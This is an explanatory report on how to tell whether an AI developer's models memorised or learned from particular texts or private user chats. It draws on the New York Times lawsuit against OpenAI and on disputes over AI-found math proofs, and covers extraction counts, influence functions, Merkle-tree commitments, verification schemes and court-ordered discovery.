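The best evidence on ordinary use comes from the New York lawsuit by the New York Times and other news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI had to hand over 20 million sampled ChatGPT conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company's expert searched them for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction. OpenAI repeated the count on 23 October in a brief opposing the publishers' own motion. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises the brief. For books, MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026) quotes a maximum of 0.00007% of conversations containing copied text, typically a few dozen words.

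The publishers' experts made similar counts, the highest of which was 0.00011% of conversations, for the Times and the Daily News group. The longest copied passages in the chats were 29 and 43 words long, so none would have counted as extraction in the study by Ahmed and colleagues. A passage of 29 words could also be a quotation that several newspapers printed.

OpenAI describes how the experts also tried to make the models reproduce articles. OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copied text in over 68,000 answers. When the expert tried harder, with over 9,400 prompts aimed at 19 articles, the models reproduced 2.3% of the text on average. The publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts, non-public models and special settings. They obtained some text from fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those articles.

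These percentages look contradictory next to the book studies, but they have different denominators.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, whole collection | Passages that Llama 3.1 70B can continue exactly | Random passages from Books3 | About 0.6% |
| Cooper and colleagues, Harry Potter | Characters inside such continuations, at a threshold of 1% | All characters in the book | 90.9% |
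| OpenAI's expert, ordinary chats | Cases of verbatim copying from the publishers' articles | 20 million conversations | 0.00012% |
| Publishers' experts, deliberate prompting | Articles reproduced in part | The articles in the lawsuit | Under 2.6% |

The count of conversations measures how often people ask for, and get, an old newspaper article. Most people use ChatGPT for other things, so the rate would be low even if the model had memorised a great deal. A low rate can still mean many copies, since a billion conversations at OpenAI's rate would contain about 1,200 cases. The publishers claim copyright in more than 10 million articles, so a model that could partly reproduce just 1% of them would hold parts of about 100,000.

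The publishers dispute the sample itself. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations that it should have kept. They also complain that OpenAI replaced over a million of the selected conversations because of the deletions, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They believe the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web, and they want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. The missing web searches matter more for the claim that ChatGPT copies articles into its answers than for memorisation, because text copied from a web page during a search isn't evidence of training.

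The publishers had expected more copying. According to OpenAI's letter to the court (2025), they and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations would contain relevant outputs, or 200 to 1,200 in the sample. "Relevant" may have included close summaries as well as verbatim copies. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the Times of manipulating prompts to force the reproductions in its complaint. Even if the Times did this, forced reproduction is evidence of training, provided the prompts didn't contain the text, though it is weak evidence of what ordinary users see.

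OpenAI also has a filter that blocks the reproduction of protected books and articles, so recent chats may understate what its models have memorised. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce 88 million conversations from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the two sides' experts identified 68 alleged reproductions in 108 million conversations, which equals these 88 million plus the other set of 20 million. That rate is lower than the 24 in 20 million for the smaller set, so the filter probably isn't the main reason that copying is rare, although the experts may have used different criteria for the two sets.

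### When a model reproduces nothing

Failing to extract a text from a model is almost no evidence that the text was absent from its training data, because a model has room to memorise only a small part of that data. *Sandman Slim* was in the Llama models' training data, but the models reproduced hardly any of it. In the newspaper case, according to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts contend that 6.3 million of the 10.8 million articles (58%) were in its training data, yet 250 million prompts recovered pieces of fewer than 2.6% of the articles.

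A model seldom memorises a text it sees only once. Suppose Berg's draft enters training a single time and raises the model's probability for each of its tokens from 0.5 to 0.55, which would be a large effect for one document. The chance of reproducing 50 tokens would rise more than a hundredfold, to 0.55⁵⁰, but that is still only about one in 10 trillion. A membership test with access to the probabilities might detect the change, but nobody would see it in the chatbot's answers.

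A model is much more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in its training data. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested, from several companies, had all memorised the same two passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain quotations that appear widely online. Berg's private draft has no such copies. Pappu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small dataset can be an exception, and researchers have recovered post-training data from open models. But little of Berg's own wording would be left to recover if another model rewrote the chat before training, or if the developer trained only on the chatbot's answers.

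Extraction tests compare words, which is a further problem for someone who suspects that a model took a method. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote scenes with the book's characters and events but different sentences. Their measure correctly scored this 0%, because it was designed to count copied text. Thom's complaint is about the route to a proof, so a search for copied wording is unlikely to support or refute it.

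### Memorised text in court

The clearest ruling on memorised text came from the Munich regional court on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court ruled largely for GEMA. It compared the outputs with the lyrics and ruled out coincidence because of the songs' length and complexity, which is the argument behind the 50-token calculation. It held that the model and its outputs both contained copies of the lyrics, that these copies infringed copyright, and that OpenAI was responsible for the outputs, not the users who wrote the prompts. OpenAI has appealed, as Ahmed and colleagues note. Song lyrics are an easy case because many websites print them in full.

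A week earlier, on 4 November, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion about an image generator. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI, whose model Stable Diffusion had trained on at least some of Getty's pictures. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The court disagreed because the model's weights didn't store the pictures. In December 2025 it gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. Getty won a limited trade mark claim because some generated images carried its watermarks.

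The Munich and London rulings differ partly because the evidence differed. In Munich the model reproduced the works nearly intact, while the London court found that the model's weights didn't contain Getty's works. Results from Cooper and colleagues suggest that one language model can fit both descriptions, as it may hold almost all of one book and almost nothing of another. The London finding also doesn't suggest that the model wasn't trained on Getty's works, since Stability had accepted that it was trained on some of them.

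In the United States, judges in two 2025 cases, against Anthropic and Meta, held that training on books can be fair use, an exception to copyright. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both judges noted that the authors hadn't shown substantial copying in the models' outputs. The New York publishers put more weight on the training data. According to PPC Land, the Times and the Daily News group are asking for judgment only on articles that closely match a text in the defendants' datasets. At least 80% of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the matching text, and the two must share a run of 16 words. Judge Sidney Stein accepted 56 outside briefs on 6 November 2026 but had not yet ruled on fair use when Hendrix (2026) described the case in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

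A ruling for the publishers would help Berg only if a developer had copied her wording. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, and Stein has held in the same litigation that one work doesn't infringe another merely by sharing its facts or ideas. That rule would cover a lemma that a model restates in different words.

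## Separating influence from independent discovery

If a chatbot states Berg's lemma in notation different from hers, Berg has no copied passage to point to, and the company can reply that the model derived the lemma independently. To decide whether it did, someone has to estimate what the model would have written without training on her chats.

### Comparing two training runs

The influence of Berg's chats is the difference between a model trained on all the developer's data and one trained on the same data without the chats, using the same method and starting weights. If the first model proves her lemma in 30% of attempts and the second in 5%, the chats added 25 percentage points. If both succeed 30% of the time, the chats made no difference to this task, even if records show they were in the data.

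A single comparison isn't reliable, because two runs on the same data produce different models when the data is shuffled differently. Suppose the success rate varies between such runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the true effect of the chats is 5 points. With one run on each side, chance alone gives the difference a standard deviation of 4√2, or 5.7 points, which is larger than the effect. With k runs on each side, the standard deviation falls to 4√(2/k), so the effect reaches three standard deviations only when k is at least 12. The developer would have to train the model 24 times to learn about one user's chats, which it could afford for a small fine-tuning stage but hardly for the pretraining of a leading model.

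### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result of retraining from a single trained model. The score of one training item on one test text is

score = −∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(item)

Here ∇L(item) is the gradient of the loss on Berg's chat, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. ∇L(test) is the same list for the disputed text, such as the model's proof of her lemma. The ᵀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change, and so how strongly the data as a whole constrains them. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts one item's gradient into how far that item moves the weights.

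A negative score means the item made the test text more probable. With n training items, leaving this one out shifts the weights by about H⁻¹·∇L(item)/n, which raises the loss on the test text by about −score/n.

The arithmetic can be checked on a model with a single weight w, which is its guess for a number, and a loss of (w − x)² on each number x. Suppose it trains on 100 numbers that average 3, so w settles at 3. One of them, Berg's, is 13, and the test number is 5. The gradient is 2(3 − 13) = −20 for Berg's number and 2(3 − 5) = −4 for the test number. The second derivative is 2, so H⁻¹ is 0.5, and the score is −(−4)(0.5)(−20) = −40. The formula predicts that leaving out Berg's number would raise the test loss by 40/100, or 0.40. Retraining without it gives w = 287/99, about 2.90, and raises the test loss from 4 to 4.41.

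The estimate is much less reliable for a language model. With a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so every practical method uses a simpler approximation. The formula also assumes that training continued until the loss could go no lower, which developers of large models don't attempt. Bae and colleagues (2022) concluded in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that in neural networks the formula approximates something narrower than the effect of retraining. It predicts how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit one item less well while keeping its weights and other predictions close to their current values.

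### What attribution methods find in large models

Grosse and colleagues (2023), mostly at Anthropic, did the early large-scale work in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, using models with up to 52 billion weights. The most influential training texts tended to share words with the test text in small models, but were more often related to it in meaning in large ones. Influence nearly vanished when a training text mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order from the test text. The team checked its estimates on smaller models against the narrower quantity that Bae and colleagues had identified, and did not retrain the large models.

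In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang and colleagues searched 160 billion tokens for the texts that had most influenced how a model with 8 billion weights completes factual statements. Their gradient method was better than an ordinary word search at finding passages that change the model's prediction, but worse at finding passages that state the fact. They measured each passage's influence by training the model on it for one more step and checking how much more probable the right answer became. As models and training data grew, the passages that influenced the prediction overlapped more with those that state the fact.

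For Berg, finding her lemma and measuring its influence are therefore separate tasks. Even if the highest-scoring texts are textbooks, her chat may still have contributed.

A text can also score highly for the wrong reason. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier studies on pretraining data, including that of Chang and colleagues, did not check whether high-scoring texts have the property being studied. Berg's chat might score highly for a proof because both use the same notation for vortex sheets, even if the proof's idea came from elsewhere.

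OLMoTrace (2025), a tool from the research institute Ai2, searches for matching text instead of using gradients. It takes an answer from one of Ai2's open OLMo models and, within seconds, finds long stretches of it that occur word for word in the model's training data, which contains trillions of tokens. Anyone can check a match by reading it, but Ai2's researchers warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. If a model had restated Berg's lemma in new words, OLMoTrace would probably find nothing.

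Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation and error involved. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, train the finished model briefly towards the disputed text and briefly away from it, and measure which training items' losses change most. They report better results than earlier methods on models with known training data. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing training items or changing their weight.

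Because the methods can disagree, someone could run several and publish only the most convenient result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) acknowledges this risk. A developer that wants others to trust its scores should choose the method before computing them. It should also score the published papers and other users' chats on the same subject, so readers can see whether Berg's chats stand out.

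Outsiders can't run any of these tests on a closed model. Influence functions and Berdoz and colleagues' method need the weights and the training items, and a tool like OLMoTrace needs the training data.

### What published work already explains

Without such scores, an accusation usually rests on resemblance between a model's result and a person's unpublished work. The likelihood ratio used in membership tests applies here too. A shared feature is stronger evidence when it would be less likely to appear if the model had never learned from that work. A feature that any competent attempt would share has a ratio near 1, so it is little evidence that the model learned from the work.

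The choice of a smooth force in the Navier–Stokes case has a ratio of about 1. Two of the official versions of the problem that OpenAI gave its agents explicitly allow a smooth force, so the groups working on those versions didn't need to think of adding one. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, a blog post about Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, also says that specialists already widely expected blowup with a smooth force to be possible. Buckmaster argued that hardly anybody took this route, and the history of the problem supports him. Most experts leave the force out because they assumed that blowup should not depend on it, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. Most recent attacks on the problem also relied on computer-assisted proofs, which Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa did without. But this history is evidence of which route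 a mathematician is likely to choose, not of what agents would do when given a version that allows a force.

The method also has a long public record. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation. The technique adds up infinitely many layers of flow, each harmless by itself, so that the combination blows up. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had done this for the Euler equations, but the layers' combined force was rough. The missing step was to make it smooth, and they had already published a version of that step for a simpler equation describing flow through a porous material. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu set out to extend that result, and they mention related work by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and their co-authors on a form of the Navier–Stokes equations with weakened viscosity.

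OpenAI's proofs therefore need to be compared by more than their titles. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck said at a press briefing that the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means from the pair's. It describes the Navier–Stokes method as similar to theirs. The papers' outlines partly suggest the reverse.

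OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* starts with a smooth flow and adds a small, localised wave. The flow amplifies the wave until it is strong enough to amplify a smaller one, and this repeats without end. Alpöge and Buckmaster also add oscillating layers one after another. The common source is public, and OpenAI's paper, as it stood in late October, acknowledges that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had also made one layer of swirling flow strengthen a smaller one. Similarity at this level is not evidence that anyone's drafts entered training.

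OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* starts from a single vortex. Fluid spirals inwards and leaves along the axis while the core narrows faster than it shortens, and the fluid's speed grows without limit. In a ring around the core, this flow alone would need an infinite force. The proof adds rapidly oscillating pulses there, which draw energy from the vortex and move momentum so that the infinite part cancels and only a smooth force remains. The paper connects this use of oscillations to earlier Euler constructions by Daneri and Székelyhidi, and it cites a paper that Buckmaster wrote with Vlad Vicol. A model could therefore have learned some of Buckmaster's approach from journals.

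OpenAI's Euler theorem has no outside force, which makes it stronger than the pair's in one respect, since a force of zero is smooth. But Buckmaster thought the pair's unfinished work on weakened viscosity suggested a path to the unforced case, so the two projects may be closer than their theorems make them look. A step that appears in both the pair's older drafts and OpenAI's proof, but in nothing published before September, would be evidence of influence.

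Thom's case needs the same sorting. InternetUA reports that he was struck by the model's detailed command of methods that were not the obvious choice, but a model trained on his published papers with Kun could have learned them without seeing his chats. The chats matter where they go beyond the papers, such as in any progress on the expander matching problem, which Notebookcheck names as a topic of the chats. Thom could list the steps found only in the chats and check whether OpenAI's proof uses any of them.

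A missing citation doesn't help to settle this. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, OpenAI's proof about packing balls in high dimensions, from the same batch of August results, used an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016, and OpenAI presented it as its own. Miller has a serious complaint about credit, but if the model reuses published ideas without attributing them, an unattributed idea is weak evidence of a private source.

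### When the same model finds the same idea twice

Close timing is also weaker evidence than it used to be. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes two teams that worked separately on unclonable encryption, which aims to stop anyone splitting an encrypted message into two usable copies. Both had heard the question at a talk in Berkeley. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra work on it in two-hour stretches and redirected the model between them. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai gave it to the same model through a custom system. Both teams credited the model with the core ideas in their papers, which they submitted 3 hours and 18 minutes apart. If one team had worked at OpenAI, the other might well have suspected it of reading their chats.

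The incident also shows how hard it is to know where one's own idea came from. Just before posting, Ananth remembered having already seen the model's first proposed construction. Anne Broadbent and several collaborators had published essentially the same construction earlier that year. The new contribution was the proof that it was secure.

Buckmaster and Alpöge also worked with models, including OpenAI's, so some choices in their drafts may have come from GPT-5.6 Sol in a Codex session. A later OpenAI model could repeat those choices without having trained on the drafts, because it trained on much of the same public material as Sol. The session logs would show whether a person or Sol first proposed each step, and only steps that a person proposed can support the claim that the later model learned from the pair.

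### Experiments that could settle it

The following experiments should give different results depending on whether the chats mattered.

| Experiment | Result that supports the claimant | Result that supports the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts and compute on a checkpoint from before the chats | It fails repeatedly, though it does nearly as well as the newer model on comparable problems | It finds the result by the same route |
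| Retraining without the chats | Success on the disputed problem drops by more than it varies between identical runs | Success stays the same |
| Blind comparison of rare choices | Experts match the developer's proof to the drafts far more often than they match control proofs | Experts do no better than chance, or the matches all have published sources |
| Shared errors | The same unusual mistake in both, absent from the literature and from models that never trained on the chats | No shared mistakes, or mistakes that other models also make |

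#### An earlier checkpoint

If the older checkpoint solves the problem, the result didn't require the chats. Failure is harder to interpret, since an older model may be worse at everything. The developer can correct for this by testing both models on control problems of similar difficulty that are unrelated to the chats. Suppose the newer model solves the disputed problem in 30 of 100 attempts and the older one in 5. If the average on the control problems rises from 6 to 29, general progress accounts for the whole gain. If it rises only from 6 to 9, the newer model learned something specific to this topic, perhaps from the chats or from a paper published between the two checkpoints. Both models need the same stored copy of the internet from before the announcement, or the older one could read the answer.

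The experiment would be cheap in Thom's case. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to solve all ten August problems cost roughly $2,000, so repeating the whole batch a hundred times would cost about $200,000. The developer would need a checkpoint trained only on data frozen before Thom's chats began.

Repeating the Navier–Stokes effort would cost far more, since Bubeck put the original computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. The setup is also difficult to repeat because OpenAI encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to combine their best insights into new prompts. A fair repeat would have to withhold the Euler result that OpenAI gave its agents, because that result may carry whatever the model learned from the drafts. The pair had worked together for most of a year, so a checkpoint from before their first session would be about a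 year old and probably too weak to be a useful comparison.

A version of this test that needs less compute would examine the first idea instead of the finished proof. The developer could ask each checkpoint 1,000 times for a plan of attack and count how often it proposes the disputed route. This would give a numerical test of Buckmaster's doubt that a model would arrive at the route from the problem statement, and of Thom's similar doubt about his own route. But even a low rate matters when the real effort is so large. If the older model never proposes the route in 1,000 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and at that rate about 30 of 10,000 agents would have proposed it.

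#### Retraining without the chats

Retraining removes the difference in age between the two models. The developer goes back to the last checkpoint before any of the chats entered the data and repeats the later stages without them. It also has to leave out synthetic examples written from the chats, ratings attached to them, and the same drafts pasted by co-authors, or the model could still learn the idea from those. The developer might manage the dozen runs with the chats and dozen without that the earlier example required if the chats entered in fine-tuning, but almost certainly not if they entered in pretraining.

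Even a positive result might not show that the discovery depended on the chats. If the model finds the lemma in 30% of attempts with the chats and 20% without them, the chats helped, but a company that makes hundreds of attempts would have found the lemma anyway. A drop from 30% to zero in repeated runs would be strong evidence that the discovery depended on the chats.

#### A blind comparison of rare choices

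Experts can compare proofs without access to the model, but they should decide what to look for before they see the developer's proof. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper is more than 160 pages long. If it contains 500 places where the writer could have chosen differently, and each has a 1% chance of matching the pair's drafts by accident, about five will match even if the model never trained on the drafts.

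The claimant should therefore list, with dates, the choices in the drafts that are neither mathematically necessary nor conventional, and strike out any that appear in the literature. OpenAI's proof fixes a small exponent below 1/100, but many mathematicians would pick such a round limit, so a match there would be weak evidence. The proof also makes the vortex slightly lopsided, with an upward bias, because a perfectly symmetric one would not amplify the pulses near its middle plane. If an old draft by the pair used the same lopsided vortex for the same reason, that would be worth investigating.

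In the next step, the developer uses a model that never trained on the chats to produce 19 control proofs of the same theorem. Experts see these mixed with the disputed proof, unlabelled, and pick the one closest to the drafts. If the disputed model learned nothing from the drafts, they have a 1 in 20 chance of picking its proof. Adding control proofs lowers this chance, but adding experts doesn't lower it much, because they all see the same proofs. Specialists who followed the news would recognise the vortex, so somebody else should first reduce each proof to a plain list of its choices.

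If the developer refuses to make control proofs, the experts can still check the list against the published proof, but they would have to guess how often each choice would occur by chance.

#### Shared errors

A shared mistake can be better evidence of influence than a shared insight, because there are usually far more ways to be wrong than to be right. Two people proving the same theorem may independently reach the same key step because the mathematics leads them to it, but they are unlikely to both misprint the exponent 5/12 as 7/12 or assume the same condition that the argument never uses.

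Suppose an independent author would make that misprint one time in 1,000, and a model that had learned from the draft would repeat it one time in 10. Finding it in the model's paper multiplies by 100 the odds that the model learned from the draft. An initial probability of 1% would rise to about 50%.

The calculation is misleading if the draft's errors came from a chatbot. Related models tend to make similar mistakes, so the same error might be common for them but rare for people. Researchers can test for this by having a model that never trained on the draft attempt the same step 1,000 times and counting how often it makes the same error. If it does so 50 times, the chance of an independent repeat is 1 in 20, and the shared error barely changes the odds.

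Lean also removes many of the errors that would be useful evidence here, because it rejects proofs with false steps. Harmless traces can survive, such as an unused assumption or a wrong reference in the written version. The agents' working may hold better evidence. If one of the 2.7 million messages showed an agent following a dead end that the pair had recorded in an old draft and never published, with the same wrong estimate at the same point, the match would be difficult to explain by the published literature alone. OpenAI has the messages and the pair have the drafts, so the search would need someone with access to both.

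## Getting the developer to open or prove its records

Most of the experiments above need old checkpoints and a lot of computing, but four of the developer's records would show whether Berg's chat was in the training data. A manifest lists every item in a dataset, with its source, its date and a hash of its text. A filter log records what the developer dropped, masked or rewrote while building the dataset, and why. The freeze date is the date after which nothing was added. A run list records which datasets went into each training run and which checkpoint came out.

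With all four, the developer could search for Berg's text, learn from the filter log that a model had rewritten her chat as item 88,214 of a certain dataset, and look up the runs that used it. But Berg would have to trust the company at each step. A company that wanted to hide her chat could delete a line from the manifest before anyone saw it.

### Committing to a dataset in advance

A developer can make later edits to a dataset detectable with a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. Suppose the dataset has four records, A, B, C and D. The developer hashes each record, hashes the results for A and B together, and does the same for C and D. It then hashes those two results into a single short string, the root, and publishes it on the day it freezes the dataset. Nobody can read the records from the root, but changing any record would change the root.

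If C is Berg's chat, the developer can later prove that the chat was in the dataset by giving her two hashes, D's and the combined hash of A and B. She hashes her own text, combines that hash with D's, combines the result with the hash for A and B, and checks that the final hash matches the published root. Each doubling of the dataset adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, proving that a dataset of a billion records includes a particular one takes 30 hashes, which fit in a kilobyte. The whole tree would take up about 64 gigabytes, so storage is no reason to refuse.

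To prove that a chat is absent, the developer has to sort the records by hash before building the tree. If the hash of Berg's chat were 500, the developer would show her the hashes 480 and 530 and prove that they are next to each other, so hers can't be between them. Somebody must also check once that the whole list is in order, because otherwise the developer could hide her chat elsewhere in the list.

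This proof works only for exact copies, so a valid proof of absence doesn't rule out a paraphrase of her lemma in the dataset. A tree of the chats as they arrived would be more useful to her than a tree of the finished dataset, provided each entry recorded what happened to the chat ("dropped after opt-out", "rewritten as item 88,214"). She could then prove what the developer had recorded about her chat at the time.

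Hashes can also leak information. A rival who guessed the wording of Berg's lemma could hash the guess and look for a match among the hashes that other people's proofs reveal. The developer can prevent this by adding a random number to each chat before hashing it and including that number in the user's data export. But the random number weakens the proof of absence, since the developer could have stored the same text with a different number.

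A root commits the developer to a list. It doesn't show that the model trained on that list and on nothing else.

### Proving that a model came from the stated data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to check whether a model was trained on the data its developer lists. The developer gives a checker the training data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the checker uses tests that need less computing to look for evidence that each checkpoint came from the stated data.

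The main sign is a short-lived kind of memorisation. For a record d and a checkpoint W, the checker computes

memorisation = (average loss of W on held-out texts) − (loss of W on d)

A model's measured memorisation of a record jumps just after it trains on the record and then fades. If the developer claims that the model trained on a batch of text between the ninth and tenth checkpoints, memorisation of that batch should peak at the tenth. When Choi and colleagues faked intermediate checkpoints by blending two real ones, the peaks were missing, and the checker needed only 1% of the data to detect this.

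The developer must also derive the order of its training data, along with the starting weights, from a hash of the entire dataset. This requirement would help Berg most, because removing any number of records after training, even just her chat out of a billion, would change the hash. The shortened list would then imply a completely different order, which the checkpoints would no longer fit.

The scheme is much worse at catching a developer that trained on her chat and never listed it. To find unlisted data, the checker retrains the model between two neighbouring checkpoints and measures how much the result differs from the checkpoint the developer reported. In the experiments, this exposed a 5% addition of computer code (about 25 million tokens by the paper's settings) to a single stretch of training. One person's chats would be a tiny fraction of that, and their effect would probably disappear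 among the small differences that hardware causes between otherwise identical runs. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations for this reason. It might still expose a developer that had concealed a large collection of user chats.

The new tests add about 1.3% to the computation of the original training run, not counting any retraining. The team simulated the attacks mainly on GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and found the memorisation pattern in open models with up to 1 billion weights. The scheme has no mathematical guarantee and doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the developer can't fix the data in advance. It also requires the developer to trust the checker with its data and weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would license training data and check what developers did with it, but predicts that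 commercial concerns will make developers reluctant to hand over such records.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove that difficulty, because they let a developer prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the inputs. In principle, a developer could publish hashes of its dataset and its weights, then prove that running the training program on that dataset produces those weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *zkLLMPoT* that proving the full training process this way takes too much computation to be practical for transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots.

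Researchers have therefore settled for proving less. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to an authorised dataset without proving every training step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) focuses on fine-tuning, which is a much smaller job than pretraining and may well be a stage where chats are used. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that the weights were trained on that data. Auditors can later request the result of a calculation on the hidden data and weights. For Berg, that could be a search for passages similar to her lemma, whereas a sorted tree can only check for exact copies. The survey presents most of this work as early prototypes.

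Liang and colleagues' own method has been tested on the largest models because it doesn't prove anything about training. The developer commits to a checkpoint, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves the checkpoint's loss on those texts. The team timed only the main operations, not a complete proof. On 512 tokens of text, these took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

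This doesn't show which data the model was trained on, but it would work for the marks that Berg planted in her drafts. The developer could prove the model's loss on her real radius and on the 999 alternatives without showing her the weights, and couldn't switch models between questions unnoticed. If each version needed its own proof, the proofs would take about a day and a half for a model with 13 billion weights. She would still need assurance that the chatbot ran on the committed checkpoint.

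Some processors have secure hardware that can run a program in a sealed area of memory and sign a statement of which program ran and the hashes of its inputs. A signed training run would link a model to a hash tree without the huge extra computation of a zero-knowledge proof. However, everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of a mathematical proof, and the method can't help with models already trained without it.

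### Letting an auditor look

For a claim like Berg's, an independent audit is simpler than any of these proofs and would usually reveal more, because an auditor can search for paraphrases, read the matches, and ask staff why a file is missing. Choi and colleagues suggest using a sealed computer cluster that both sides trust. The full data and weights would stay inside it, and the developer would disclose only hashes elsewhere.

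Berg would give her text to the auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would put it through the developer's masking program, search the datasets made from user chats, and look up which training runs used any matching data. It would also be worth comparing the list of runs with the computing cluster's job records, because a run left off the list would still have occupied thousands of chips. The public report could state in a few lines whether the search found the text, which dataset contained it, which checkpoints were trained on it, and how many known test passages the search missed.

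The value of an audit depends on the auditor's independence and access. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor and decides which folders to open, a finding that the text is absent is little better evidence than the developer's own denial. The developer has a legitimate interest in keeping its data mixture secret, but a report on whether the text is present wouldn't reveal the mixture.

### What the New York Times case forced open

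The lawsuit by the New York Times and other publishers has led to something close to such an audit, though under a court order and between parties that distrust each other. In February 2024 the newspaper asked OpenAI for documents on the use of its articles in "training or fine tuning" and for a list of every sample in the training datasets. OpenAI offered to let the plaintiffs inspect the pretraining data for the models behind ChatGPT. In September 2024 it told the court that it did "not currently have tools" to search those datasets efficiently. It proposed that the plaintiffs search the data themselves, on laptops it would provide in a single room in San Francisco, and the court agreed.

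The publishers' experts eventually estimated what share of the articles was in the data. In July 2026, however, the News Plaintiffs asked the judge to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had hidden that it could search all along. They allege that it had searched its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their work even before the first of them sued. Their main evidence is the April 2026 testimony of an OpenAI witness whom the judge had ordered back for a second round of questions, but the public version of the filing omits the crucial passages. OpenAI answered on 14 August that the publishers were mischaracterising events and attacking routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

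If the publishers are right, it took them more than two years, several hearings and a repeat deposition to disprove "we can't search our data". A user who gets that answer from a help desk has no way to test it. OpenAI's offer of inspection covered pretraining data, but Berg would want the fine-tuning datasets that a developer makes from chats.

The other large disclosure concerned ChatGPT conversations. In July 2025 the plaintiffs asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI keeps. OpenAI offered 20 million de-identified logs, a number it described as "surely more than enough" according to the National Law Review, and the plaintiffs accepted. That October OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million itself and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, arguing that this would better protect its users' privacy.

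Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on 7 November 2025. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) sets out her reasons. Conversations unrelated to the newspapers were also relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends on how people use ChatGPT in general. Wang accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, but thought it was protected well enough by the small size of the sample, the de-identification, and a court order restricting what the lawyers could do with the logs. In December she refused to reconsider because OpenAI had brought no new facts, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

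District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secret wiretaps, but Stein said that ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily and that nobody disputed its right to keep them. He also found no rule that a court must choose the least burdensome form of disclosure. However, the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his conclusion that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", a lower bar than agreeing that they struck the best balance.

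OpenAI planned to run the search itself. As Data Privacy and Security Insider also points out, when one side controls the search tool and decides what counts as a match, the other side can't check that the results are complete. The same objection applies when a developer searches its own datasets for Berg's lemma and reports that it found nothing.

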